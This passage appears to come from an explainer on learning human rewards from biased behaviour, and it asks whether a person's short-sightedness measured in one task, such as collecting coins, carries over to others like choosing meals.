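The coin experiment helps only if the walker is as short-sighted about food as about coins. Suppose he overlooks distant coins but plans his meals well, and takes the snack because it is worth 10 to him and the meal only 4. A learner that assumed he was equally short-sighted about food would treat the evenings he took the snack as no evidence of how much he values the meal. If it then sent him to the meal, he would lose 6.08.

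Shah and colleagues call their assumption of a constant planner very strong. They think people plan the same way across variations of one task but probably have different biases in different tasks, because people use rules of thumb specific to each task. Their experiments couldn't test this, since every demonstrator was a program that used the same planner on every grid. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only the kinds of behaviour in the training data. Given a new kind, the network would still return a reward, with no warning that the behaviour was unlike its training data.

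The other methods depend less on carrying a bias over from one task to another, because they estimate it from the same choices as the reward. Virk and colleagues' method requires β to stay constant throughout a game, and an exclusion restriction assumes that the walker discounts the same way whichever sign he sees. Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate each person's bias as a change in the weights of a task's features. In their grid world each square has its own weight, so a bias learned on one grid has no defined meaning on another.

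Schwarzer and colleagues cite several projects that used people's behaviour in tasks with known rewards to estimate their β or their beliefs about how the environment responds. Such measurements are therefore possible, but a good estimate in one task may not hold in another. In the limited evidence available, anchoring seems to differ even between chocolate and wine, and β may differ between demonstrating a task and comparing attempts at it.

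A researcher could test this by measuring the walker's foresight with coins, then using that measurement to infer what he wants in a different task where the reward is also known, such as collecting points towards a prize. If the inferred rewards were wrong, the researcher would know not to assume that he has the same foresight with food. If they were right in several such tasks, that assumption would be more reasonable, though the researcher still couldn't check it for food.
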